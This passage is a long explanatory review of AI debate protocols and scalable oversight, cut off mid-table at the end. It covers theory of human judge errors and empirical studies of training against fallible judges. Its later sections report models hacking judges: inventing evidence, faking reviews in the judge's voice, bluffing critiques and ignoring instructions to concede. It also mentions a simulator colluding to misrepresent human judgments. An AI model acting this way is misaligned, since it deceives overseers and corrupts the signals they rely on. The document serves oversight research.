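In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε now measures how often the assumptions may fail. To guarantee 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 4 and three levels, each assumption about Alice's arguments must fail on at most about one question in 25,600. An attempt to train language models with this protocol also had problems that the theory does not cover.

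If Alice has no stable argument, Bob can defeat her even when she is right. Completeness can therefore fail when an argument is unstable, but soundness is not affected. Soundness depends on the human answer at the last stage, which the proof assumes is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* leaves systematic human errors to future work.

The stability condition limits how far those errors can spread. If people misjudge each final sub-claim with probability at most ε, the chance that full human examination reaches the wrong conclusion is at most ρ<sup>*d*</sup>ε. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an error rate of 0.1 per cent at the bottom could become 6.4 per cent at the top. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and is no longer useful.

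### Checking one sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives Bob a simpler task:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Her answers must imply the original claim.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the argument. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random using the weights described earlier, and Alice splits that one in turn.
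4. After *d* levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument, so he can use this strategy even when he doesn't know where the flaw is. But the strategy also makes Alice lose if she relies on 50 papers out of 99, even when all 50 support her.

If Alice's original claim is false, she loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. A number of runs proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup> log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, therefore catches her with high probability. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 293 runs are enough to catch a false claim 99 per cent of the time. If each claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments.

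Following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both players. This is stronger than a Stackelberg equilibrium, because Bob doesn't need to adapt to Alice's strategy. The result assumes that an honest Alice can find a low-sensitivity argument and answer all of its sub-claims.

It also assumes that the person at the last step is right. The table shows the effect of random errors by this person when ρ = 4 and there are three levels.

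| Judge's error rate | Honest Alice wins | Dishonest Alice wins at most | Honest Alice wins 293 runs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 88.8% | Almost never |

Honesty remains Alice's best response, and even at a 10 per cent error rate it keeps four fifths of its advantage. But if the judge errs 1 per cent of the time, a test that accepts a claim only if Alice wins every run would reject most true claims. Such a test requires 293 correct judgments, so it is itself an argument that depends on every step.

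More votes can solve this if the errors are independent. If 101 people vote on every final sub-claim and each is right 70 per cent of the time, an honest Alice has a 99.6 per cent chance of winning all 293 runs. This takes about 29,600 human judgments, still far fewer than 970,299. More votes would not help if people made the same mistakes. Such mistakes on about 0.5 per cent of the final sub-claims could reverse the conclusion if they fell in the worst places.

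Even when honesty is the best response, learning from a fallible judge can be hard. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) models debate as online learning, in which a learner faces questions one after another and improves from feedback. It proves that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the learner learns. It also finds cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge, even one who makes no mistakes.

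No protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better than the random check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, such a protocol needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions to the oracle to reach the right answer with probability 1 − ε, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 90 per cent reliability takes at least 52 questions.

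The proof compares two possible oracles that differ only on a set of final sub-claims large enough to reverse the conclusion. When sensitivity is high, one can always choose this set so that the checker is unlikely to query anything in it. If the checker doesn't, it gets the same answers from both oracles and cannot tell which conclusion is right.

Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this limit, even though its judge answers only a constant number of questions. The limit also applies to the questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting human judgment, and in doubly-efficient debate he may have to examine the whole argument before he can point to a flaw.

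### Spot checks without an opponent

Low sensitivity can also make an opponent unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed proofs for a single prover, partly because debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. They call a procedure *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. This implies that ρ is at most about 1/ε.

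In the most efficient version for robust procedures, the prover lists every question the procedure asks the oracle, along with the answers. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so the prover cannot change the list later. It then proves that these answers lead to the claimed result. Finally, the verifier picks about 2/ε entries at random, asks the human oracle the same questions, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

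When 66 of 99 papers support a claim, changing any 16 answers would not change the result, so ε is 16/99 and the verifier needs 13 checks. These checks catch a prover with 17 or more false answers about 91 per cent of the time. This version assumes a prover with realistic limits on computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against a prover with unlimited power, but these take the verifier more time.

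Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such single-prover method can work for every procedure that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues found one exception, in which the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial and a single check is enough. They suggest using this for databases, which designers can convert into that form.

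In the robust version, the prover can give a few false answers without changing the result, but the verifier's spot checks still rely on the human oracle. If people err at random on 1 per cent of questions, a verifier that makes 13 checks rejects an honest prover about 12 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest rewording questions, or asking several people and taking the majority, to make a procedure more robust. They leave open how to model this formally, and both methods work only to the extent that the errors are independent.

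Human errors also reduce the margin of safety against a dishonest prover. If people would misjudge 10 of the 99 papers, the result can tolerate only 6 more false answers from the prover, and the verifier needs 33 checks instead of 13. If people would wrongly reject 17 of the 66 supporting papers, their answers lead to the wrong conclusion, and a prover who reports those answers faithfully will pass every check.

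## Systematic judge errors in unknown places

Recursive debates and spot checks can establish that people would agree with each step of an argument, but not that they would be right. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looked for a protocol that still works when people are sometimes systematically wrong and nobody knows where.

Existing debate protocols assume that the full procedure of asking people about every step would give a safe answer. This is a strong assumption because if people are always wrong about some question, the procedure has to reach its answer by asking different ones. Irving instead starts with a procedure that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or only random ones, and adds an explicit limit on their systematic errors. The human oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by a probability distribution μ that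 describes how often each question comes up.

The limit applies only to errors in unknown places. If designers already know that people misjudge a certain type of question, they can handle those questions separately.

### Letting Bob overwrite answers

Irving's protocol gives Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, the power to change some of the human answers:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject. Their total weight under μ cannot exceed ε.
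2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the human oracle, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can reject ten. Alice claims that a bridge design is safe, and people judge each part of her argument in her favour unless the table lists a different judgement.

| Alice's argument | Answers Bob must change | Winner |
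|---|---|---|
| Twelve steps, all of which must hold | 1 | Bob |
| A majority of 61 test reports must support the design, and 38 do | 8 | Bob |
| A majority of 61 test reports must support the design, and 45 do | 15 | Alice |

The same power that lets Bob catch false claims also lets him defeat the first two arguments even if the bridge is safe. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and only 28 reports are favourable, but people misread seven others as favourable, which gives Alice 35. Bob can reject those seven questions and restore the correct answers, so Alice loses her majority. As long as people are wrong on no more than ten of the 1,000 questions, he can correct every mistake that a false argument relies on.

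A true argument must therefore win despite both people's mistakes and Bob's changes. If people wrongly dismiss four of the 45 favourable reports, Bob can reduce the remaining 41 to 31, which is still a majority, but if they dismiss five, Alice loses.

Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. With realistic debaters, the result would cover only sets of errors with a short enough description. For example, it might cover errors that follow a rule such as "people trust any report with a large sample", but not thousands of unrelated mistakes. Irving expects that something useful can still be proved in this case, but is not confident.

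### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

The protocol is incomplete until someone specifies μ. μ could describe the questions people normally face, which Irving calls the natural distribution, or the questions that trained debaters end up putting to people, which he calls the induced distribution. The two may be very different, because debaters choose how the argument develops.

Suppose people are always wrong on a particular 1 per cent of ordinary questions and always right on the rest. The table shows what happens as debaters draw more of their questions from that 1 per cent.

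| Share of the debate's questions from the weak 1% | Human error rate in the debate | Chance that people judge five steps in a row correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |

In the last row, people make 50 times as many errors as they do on ordinary questions, although they still judge any given question the same way. Irving concludes that a low error rate on the natural distribution is not enough to make debate safe.

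Human accuracy can vary this much between questions. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, judges named the culprit 72 per cent of the time in one story and 29 per cent in another. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that optimisation will push AI research agents towards the kinds of mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

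Either choice of μ creates a problem for the overwriting protocol. If designers measure Bob's 1 per cent against ordinary questions, he can reject the entire weak set and correct all of people's errors. But when half of the debate's questions come from that set, he can also overwrite half of the answers supporting a true claim, or about 30 of the 61 test reports. That is twice as many as he needs to defeat even Alice's strongest argument.

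If designers calculate the 1 per cent from the debate's own questions, Bob can overwrite only one answer in a hundred. Most true arguments would survive this. But people are now wrong on 50 answers in a hundred, so Bob cannot correct enough of them to stop a false claim.

A practical advantage of the induced distribution is that designers can always find it by recording what trained debaters ask, even when they don't know the natural distribution. With either distribution, designers still have to assume how often people are wrong.

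### A saved copy of Bob

Even with a known μ, Bob cannot simply hand over his set of rejected questions. He would need to mark every possible question as accepted or rejected, and for questions only 100 binary digits long, the list would have about 10<sup>30</sup> entries. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, a form of debate in which one debater can question an earlier copy of the other:

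1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Asking Cliff whether he rejects a question takes the place of looking it up in the list.
3. The protocol draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. If a question for the human oracle comes up and Cliff rejects it, Bob decides the answer.

Cliff returns to his saved state before each query, so he cannot adjust his answers to what has happened since. Alice and Bob both come later than Cliff and can anticipate what he will reject. The check in the third step also takes few resources because it needs no human judgments. In a sample of 10,000 questions, rejection rates of 1 and 2 per cent produce about 100 and 200 rejections, so the protocol can easily distinguish them.

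The unsolved difficulty is that Cliff must work out his whole strategy before the debate begins. The best question to reject may appear only after Alice has split her claim several times, in ways Cliff did not foresee.

Irving suggests that it may be possible to build Cliff gradually as the argument unfolds, but does not know how. Dividing Bob's allowance of rejections among the branches of the argument, with five for one branch and five for another, is difficult because the same question can come up in both. Bob might reject it in one branch and accept it in the other, and the protocol would have to decide which branch's allowance a rejection counts against.

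### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but many of the questions people would have to judge have no known answers to compare theirs with.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. People answer some questions more accurately when they have more resources, such as a team of experts and more time. Comparing ordinary judgments with these better ones gives some information about ε if μ is known, though Irving concedes that knowing μ is hard.

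Such a comparison reveals only the mistakes that the experts do not share. It also takes a fair amount of work, since even finding no mistakes in 300 randomly drawn questions would only just show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of detectable errors is below 1 per cent.

The other option is for designers to raise ε until the system can no longer make progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that useful arguments can tolerate, which may be lower than the rate at which people actually err. If progress stops when ε reaches 2 per cent but people are wrong on 3 per cent of questions, the tuned protocol will still accept some false claims.

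Wei Dai also asked which questions have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors, and offered a pessimistic analogy, though he was unsure how relevant it was. His analogy replaces the human oracle with one that can tell whether any computer program will eventually halt, which no algorithm can do for every program. Alice claims that a certain program halts, and μ gives all programs equal weight. Only a tiny fraction of programs bear on her claim, so Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about all of them. Alice appears to have little chance unless she can prove the claim without the oracle.

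Human questions could have the same problem if μ is spread over many questions. If there are a million equally common questions and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can reject 10,000 of them, more than enough to cover every question in the bridge argument.

The analogy assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the claim. Wei Dai asked whether this was right, but Irving's reply dealt only with ε. In the version with Cliff, the question does come first. If Bob had to choose before seeing the question, a set of 10,000 questions would usually include no more than one or two of the 61 test reports, unless he happened to target bridges. In principle, he could still correct people's real mistakes, which don't depend on what Alice claims. But he would have to know all of them in advance, which is even more than Cliff has to do under the protocol.

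Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the field needs a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation can push their errors in a particular direction. A single ε leaves out these differences, which designers could use to predict some of the places where people will be wrong.

### The assumption of good human input

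The debate safety case from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, depends on a similar assumption of good human input. It requires human judgments, or an AI model's simulation of them, to be reliable enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". The distribution matters because a judge who is reliable on ordinary questions might not meet this condition once the debaters choose the questions.

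Buhl and colleagues divide the assumption into two claims, that people's systematic error is bounded relative to reality and that the simulation's systematic error is bounded relative to the people it imitates. The errors can add up, so if people are wrong on 1 per cent of the relevant questions and the simulation departs from their judgment on another 1 per cent, as many as 2 per cent of verdicts could be wrong.

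To test the claim about people, Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare judgments with known answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fields without known answers. In those fields, researchers can check whether judgments look reasonable or show known biases, but they could miss biases nobody has identified. It is also unclear how low systematic error must be.

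The main risk to the claim about the simulation is that the model simulating human judgment deliberately misrepresents it, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

The safety case can hold even if some verdicts are wrong. Since nobody can tell where the reward signal fails, UK AISI assumes that each remaining error has the worst possible result, and limits the argument to settings where serious harm would take many bad actions. Suppose a system takes 2,000 actions in each run, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and sabotaging a research project would take ten bad actions. The system would average two bad actions per run, but it could still sabotage the project by taking ten in one run out of five and none in the others.

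### Oracles that tell the truth if asked again

Computer scientists studied unreliable oracles long before AI debate. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) describes a weak verifier that consults an all-powerful and trustworthy oracle, while an adversary can alter the messages between them. Some messages always get through unchanged. If one answer in ten is genuine, asking the same question 50 times produces at least one genuine answer 99.5 per cent of the time. But the verifier cannot tell which answers are genuine, and a majority vote would not help because the adversary may have forged the other nine tenths.

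Feige and colleagues compare this to a judge hearing two lawyers, only one of whom wants the judge to learn the facts. Suppose the question is which side can force a win from some position in a board game, and the two advisers disagree. The verifier asks each adviser to play the side they say will win. The honest adviser has picked the winning side and knows the best moves, so the verifier only has to follow the game to the end and see who wins.

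A more elaborate version works even when the verifier cannot tell which answers came from the same source. Feige and colleagues proved that a verifier in this noisy-oracle model can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class that the 2018 debate proposal later used.

This protocol can work when 90 per cent of answers are false, whereas 1 per cent causes trouble in Irving's example. The main reason is that the protocol's verifier makes no mistakes. The noisy oracle plays the debaters' role, and the verifier can recognise a legal move and a finished game without help. In Irving's problem, the human oracle settles the last step, and asking again gives the same wrong answer.

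Other models of noise also assume errors that are easier to handle. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues studied decision procedures in which each step gives the wrong answer with a constant probability, in *Computing with noisy information*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses the variable oracle from doubly-efficient debate. This oracle's answers to a repeated question are independent, so a verifier can average them. Averaging works less well with human judges, whose biases UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as highly correlated over time and between judges.

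### Results since the proposal

One open problem in the same agenda, a version of Irving's idea, is whether prover–estimator debate could let Bob, the estimator, block questions to the human oracle that exploit systematic bias. Later work has clarified parts of the problem but has not solved it.

Chen and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of the questions the procedure asks, which avoids the choice between natural and induced distributions. The prover cannot make an error look rare by comparing it with thousands of unrelated questions. But knowing whether a procedure is robust enough would require knowing how often people are wrong on those particular questions.

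A result in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* implies a limit on ε for every choice of μ. If an argument has an overall sensitivity of *R*, then for any distribution of weight over its final questions, errors on some set with at most 1/*R* of the weight can reverse the conclusion. An argument with three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each has an *R* of at least 64, so Bob can defeat it whenever ε is at least 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent. If the argument's questions make up only part of μ, an even smaller ε is enough.

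*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* examines how wrong verdicts affect players who are still learning. In its model, the verdict may be wrong in up to *k* rounds, and the players do not know which. They cooperate to learn the right answers but see only the verdict on each debate, never the answer itself.

In one example, the correct answer is the same in every round, but on each question one combination of arguments misleads the judge. If the judge always follows its rule, the players can keep their expected number of mistakes below nine, however long training lasts. If an average of 1,000 verdicts in 3,000 rounds depart from the rule, there are cases where the players, whatever they do, give at least 1,500 wrong answers on average, which is no better than guessing. A learner who saw the answers directly, with a random third of them wrong, would soon find the correct answer by following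 the majority.

Let *d* be the worst-case number of mistakes for the best non-random strategy when every verdict follows the judge's rule. With *k* wrong verdicts, some problems force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*, and a randomised strategy can keep the expected number to at most 16*kd*. In ordinary online learning, the corresponding bound is *k* plus a term that grows more slowly, so the learner's error rate eventually approaches the rate of wrong feedback. In learning through debate, the error rate may stay well above the rate of wrong feedback.

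## Debaters trained against a frozen judge

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models against fallible judges to see which errors the players learn to exploit. Most kept the judge frozen. Such training can improve one of three outcomes while damaging another. Answer accuracy is how often the player's own answers are right, judge accuracy is how often the verdicts match the truth, and critic honesty is how far a critic's objections point to real flaws.

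### Players without an opponent

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether a lone player would learn to fool people. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to imitate human ratings and a language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. After training on reading questions, the language model was right about as often as before, but people with three minutes per question approved its answers more often. In one version, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The language model had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly.

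Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, blame much of this result on the training set-up. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the code cut each one to 482, and the reward model saw none of the story. A player without the text needed to answer correctly can raise its reward only by becoming more convincing.

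Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describes a partial replication without human judges. With full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again, accuracy was lower but still did not fall during training, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. Wen's team replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long text.

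In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models that could see the whole problem. The models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics against eight frozen judges, in 12 pairings. Each judge read the problem and the solution and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. The table shows results for six pairings on new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

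| Judge | Player | Answers that are right | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

Acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger player gained 5 points, so the judges' errors had probably limited its improvement. The smaller player did not detectably improve even with these rewards, but its accuracy did not collapse as it had with the weakest judges.

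Before training the players, Wang measured how reliably each judge scored right solutions above wrong ones. The players learned to exploit the more reliable judges less (a rank correlation of −0.69), but even the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, went from accepting about a fifth of wrong answers to accepting about half. That rise was 37 per cent of the largest possible increase, compared with 67 per cent for a Llama judge and 85 per cent for an OLMo judge of similar size, so size alone did not protect a judge.

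The speed of judge hacking may depend more on the judge's own quality than on how far the judge is ahead of the player. Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance suggest this. In one, the smaller player fooled a judge six times its size sooner than the larger player fooled a judge five times its size. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations.

The wrong answers that passed looked like ordinary solutions. In one that the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the player adds these to get 31 instead of 41.

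Training can also make a player's mistakes more convincing without making them more frequent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model gave about as many wrong answers after training as before, but the share of them accepted by a frozen copy of the original judge rose from 44 to 93 per cent. This judge was the strictest of three before training and the most easily fooled afterwards. In the main experiment, which used a smaller model, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers when only 20 per cent were right. Rewarding exact matches with the true answer removed the effect.

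Whether a player finds a particular error depends on how often the judge accepts the faulty pattern and how often the player produces it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore measures both rates for each suspicious pattern before training. Some judges accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, but reinforcement learning can reward this only if the player tries it. At 64 answers per step, as in Wang's experiments, 150 steps produce 9,600 answers. A trick the player tries once in 1,000 answers would come up about ten times and could spread, while one it tries once in a million would probably never appear.

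Letting the judge reason before its verdict seems to help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a much stronger model to evaluate players trained by small judges. Players trained by judges that did not reason eventually scored very poorly with the stronger model, despite high rewards from their own judge. Players trained by reasoning judges reached a higher peak score with the stronger model, then declined by less.

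### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether an opponent can prevent this decline. Arnesen and colleagues had trained debaters earlier, but they assigned each debater a side, so training could not change which answers the debaters gave. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice solved competition mathematics problems and could give any answer.

One model, from the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob under different instructions, and each training batch was split about evenly between the two roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 67 per cent of the test problems itself. The player at first solved slightly fewer than the judge, but soon solved more.

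Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent without an opponent, 74.7 per cent with Bob as critic, and 77.3 per cent with rewards based on the true answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The gain is modest, and the 77.3 per cent figure comes from a single run.

Training with Bob helped more after Alice's accuracy peaked. From then on, her accuracy held steady if she trained with Bob, but fell if she trained alone, even as her reward kept rising. Developers who lack an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they cannot stop training there.

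Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the two always match and 0 when they are unrelated. If half of Alice's solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.61. If Alice learns to get 80 per cent of her wrong solutions accepted, it drops to 0.14. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

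Trained without Bob, Alice learned to cite her own authority, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. She also wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of the absent Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions included this impersonation by the 30 per cent mark of training, and almost all did by the 60 per cent mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

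In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to count the possible orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 either remains or does not, which gives 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possibilities.

Alice answered 128 because she overlooked letter 9. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may type it at any of *k* + 1 points in the afternoon's order. Adding these *k* + 2 possibilities for every set of remaining letters gives the correct answer, 704. Alice padded her solution with imaginary reviews in which Bob finds no flaws and the judge calls it an easy win, and the real judge accepted her answer.

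Tricks of this kind may transfer easily to new problems. Rewards rose more evenly across training and test problems when they were based on the judge's verdicts rather than on true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the player could learn a trick from a few problems and use it on all the others.

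With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop the same late-stage tricks, though she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, for example by asking whether numbers should be real or complex. At first he often conceded that Alice was right, but by late in training he rarely did, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions.

The researchers paired versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training to see whether their strategies had settled. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25 per cent of the run and Alice after about 40 per cent, and there was no clear sign that the two were cycling through strategies. These debates were therefore closer to equilibrium play than debates between untrained models, but Bob was clearly not honest in that equilibrium.

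### Why critiques needed a word limit

In early runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge overrated long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit his private reasoning.

All three word limits produced similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. But a short limit may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, a critic will hack the judge unless designers restrict it.

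In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues attribute Bob's advantage to the order of play. Bob can tailor his attack to Alice's solution, while she must write one that can survive any attack. If speaking last lets Bob win almost every debate, Alice gets almost no reward for either a right or a wrong answer, so she no longer learns from training which to prefer. This can happen even if falsehood is not the better strategy.

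### Harsh critiques and rising accuracy

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent project in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed and criticised solutions to competition problems. One of the judges was a smaller Llama model. The critic learned to denounce every proposal, in strong emotional language, as incomplete or unproven. As this judge hacking grew worse, the judge rejected more correct proposals, yet the proposer, Alice's counterpart, became more accurate.

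In a four-turn version where the critic spoke last, the critic learned to agree with the proposal at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from one run of each protocol. The players could already solve most of the problems before training, and the researchers had limited how much the players could write, so part of the gain may be the players recovering that ability under the limit.

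A table of rewards shows why answers can improve while judge accuracy falls. In this example, 80 per cent of proposals are right and the proposer earns 1 for each accepted proposal.

| Critic | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Gain from being right | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 82% |
| Harsh, and equally damaging to every proposal | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 58% |
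| Harsh, and wins almost every debate | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 21% |
| Harsh, and more damaging to right proposals | 30% | 40% | −0.10 | 36% |

In the second row, the critic lowers every proposal's chance of acceptance by 40 points. This makes the judge much less accurate, but the gap between right and wrong proposals stays the same. Many training algorithms compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the average. If two right answers score 0.9 each and two wrong ones 0.5, the right answers are 0.2 above the average. If the critic lowers all four scores by 0.4, the right answers are still 0.2 above the average.

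The concurrent project fits the second row best, since its proposer kept improving while its judge got worse. DeepMind's early runs without a word limit look more like the third row. In the last row, the proposer would learn to give wrong answers, which could happen if, for example, correct solutions were longer and gave the critic more steps to attack. We can't tell which row applies from judge accuracy, because it is higher in the last row than in the third.

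The critic's dishonesty matters more if developers keep using the critic after training. In the blog post, DeepMind accepts that Bob, the critic, may lie because it plans to discard him after training and use only Alice's first answer. It compares him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. The same critic would be a poor choice for checking a deployed system's work, because people would act on the critic's objections and the judge's verdicts.

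### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on the debate. Alice fooled this judge quickly when she trained alone. Adding Bob slowed the decline in her accuracy, and giving Alice a rebuttal after Bob's critique slowed it further. With the rebuttal, her accuracy nearly matched what she reached in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Preliminary runs with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

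The rebuttal did not make either player more honest. With the weak judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or accusing her of misreading the problem, often in bold type and capitals. Alice used similar formatting in her rebuttal and accused Bob in turn. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical details when both sides replied, and both its judgments and Alice's first answers became more accurate.

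The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers and hide her mistakes. Training soon overrode the instruction, in debate and when she played alone, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. When they also told Bob to mislead the weak judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. Verdicts became less accurate, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than a habit from earlier training.

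A further experiment separated a critic's ability to find the truth from its ability to persuade the judge of it. The researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob according to the true answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for his own assessment, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely. If so, honest criticism earns little reward even when the critic can identify the right answer, and bluffing becomes relatively more attractive.

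### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a fixed critic does not work as well as a trained one. In their preliminary runs, Alice was no better off with an untrained critic than with none, and they call training Alice and the critic together essential. A fixed critic would otherwise be preferable, because training a critic is expensive and teaches it to mislead.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, its researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A judge scored every combination. They then simulated stronger players by selection, a method called best-of-N:

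1. To strengthen the critic, draw several critiques of a solution at random and keep the one that hurts it most.
2. Give each solution the average score that it would earn against such a critic.
3. To strengthen the proposer, draw several solutions and keep the one with the highest of these scores.

If the proposer draws *n* times from 50 solutions, with repeats allowed, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked *r*th from the bottom is

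(*r*/50)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/50)<sup>*n*</sup>

With ten draws, the judge's top-rated solution wins 18 per cent of the time and one of its top five wins 65 per cent. The researchers can vary *n* separately for each player without generating anything new.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both players on 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions the judge liked lowered their accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an unselected critic removed this effect. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Giving a lone proposer extra thinking time worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles but better on proofs.

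Selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. It helped on five of ten programming problems, because the stronger critics computed an input on which the program failed. It hurt on another, because even the best critic could not find such an input and made vague or mistaken objections instead. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging one added little in most settings. Using several critiques may therefore help mainly by reducing random error in the score.

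The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How players improve | Reinforcement learning across many problems | Selection among samples for each problem |
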